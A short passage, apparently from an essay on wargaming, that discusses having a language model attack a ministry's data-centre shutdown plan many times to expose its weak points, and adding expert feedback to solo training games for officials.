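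Using models to look for gaps in a plan depends even less on whether they behave like people. A ministry with a plan for shutting down infected data centres could have a model attack the plan 500 times, each time from a different starting point. If one run shows that the plan depends on a phone network the attacker has already disabled, an engineer can check that the next day. The other 499 runs can be repetitive or silly, provided somebody has time to read them. Finding nothing would prove little, because all 500 attacks would come from the same model.

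Solo games could also give practice to people who will never be invited to a RAND exercise, such as hospital managers or local officials. But practice without feedback didn't bring the Marines in the ShadowBox study any closer to the experts, so a solo game should pause at one or two decisions to show what people with relevant experience chose and why. People would have to write those pages, but a game would need only a few.
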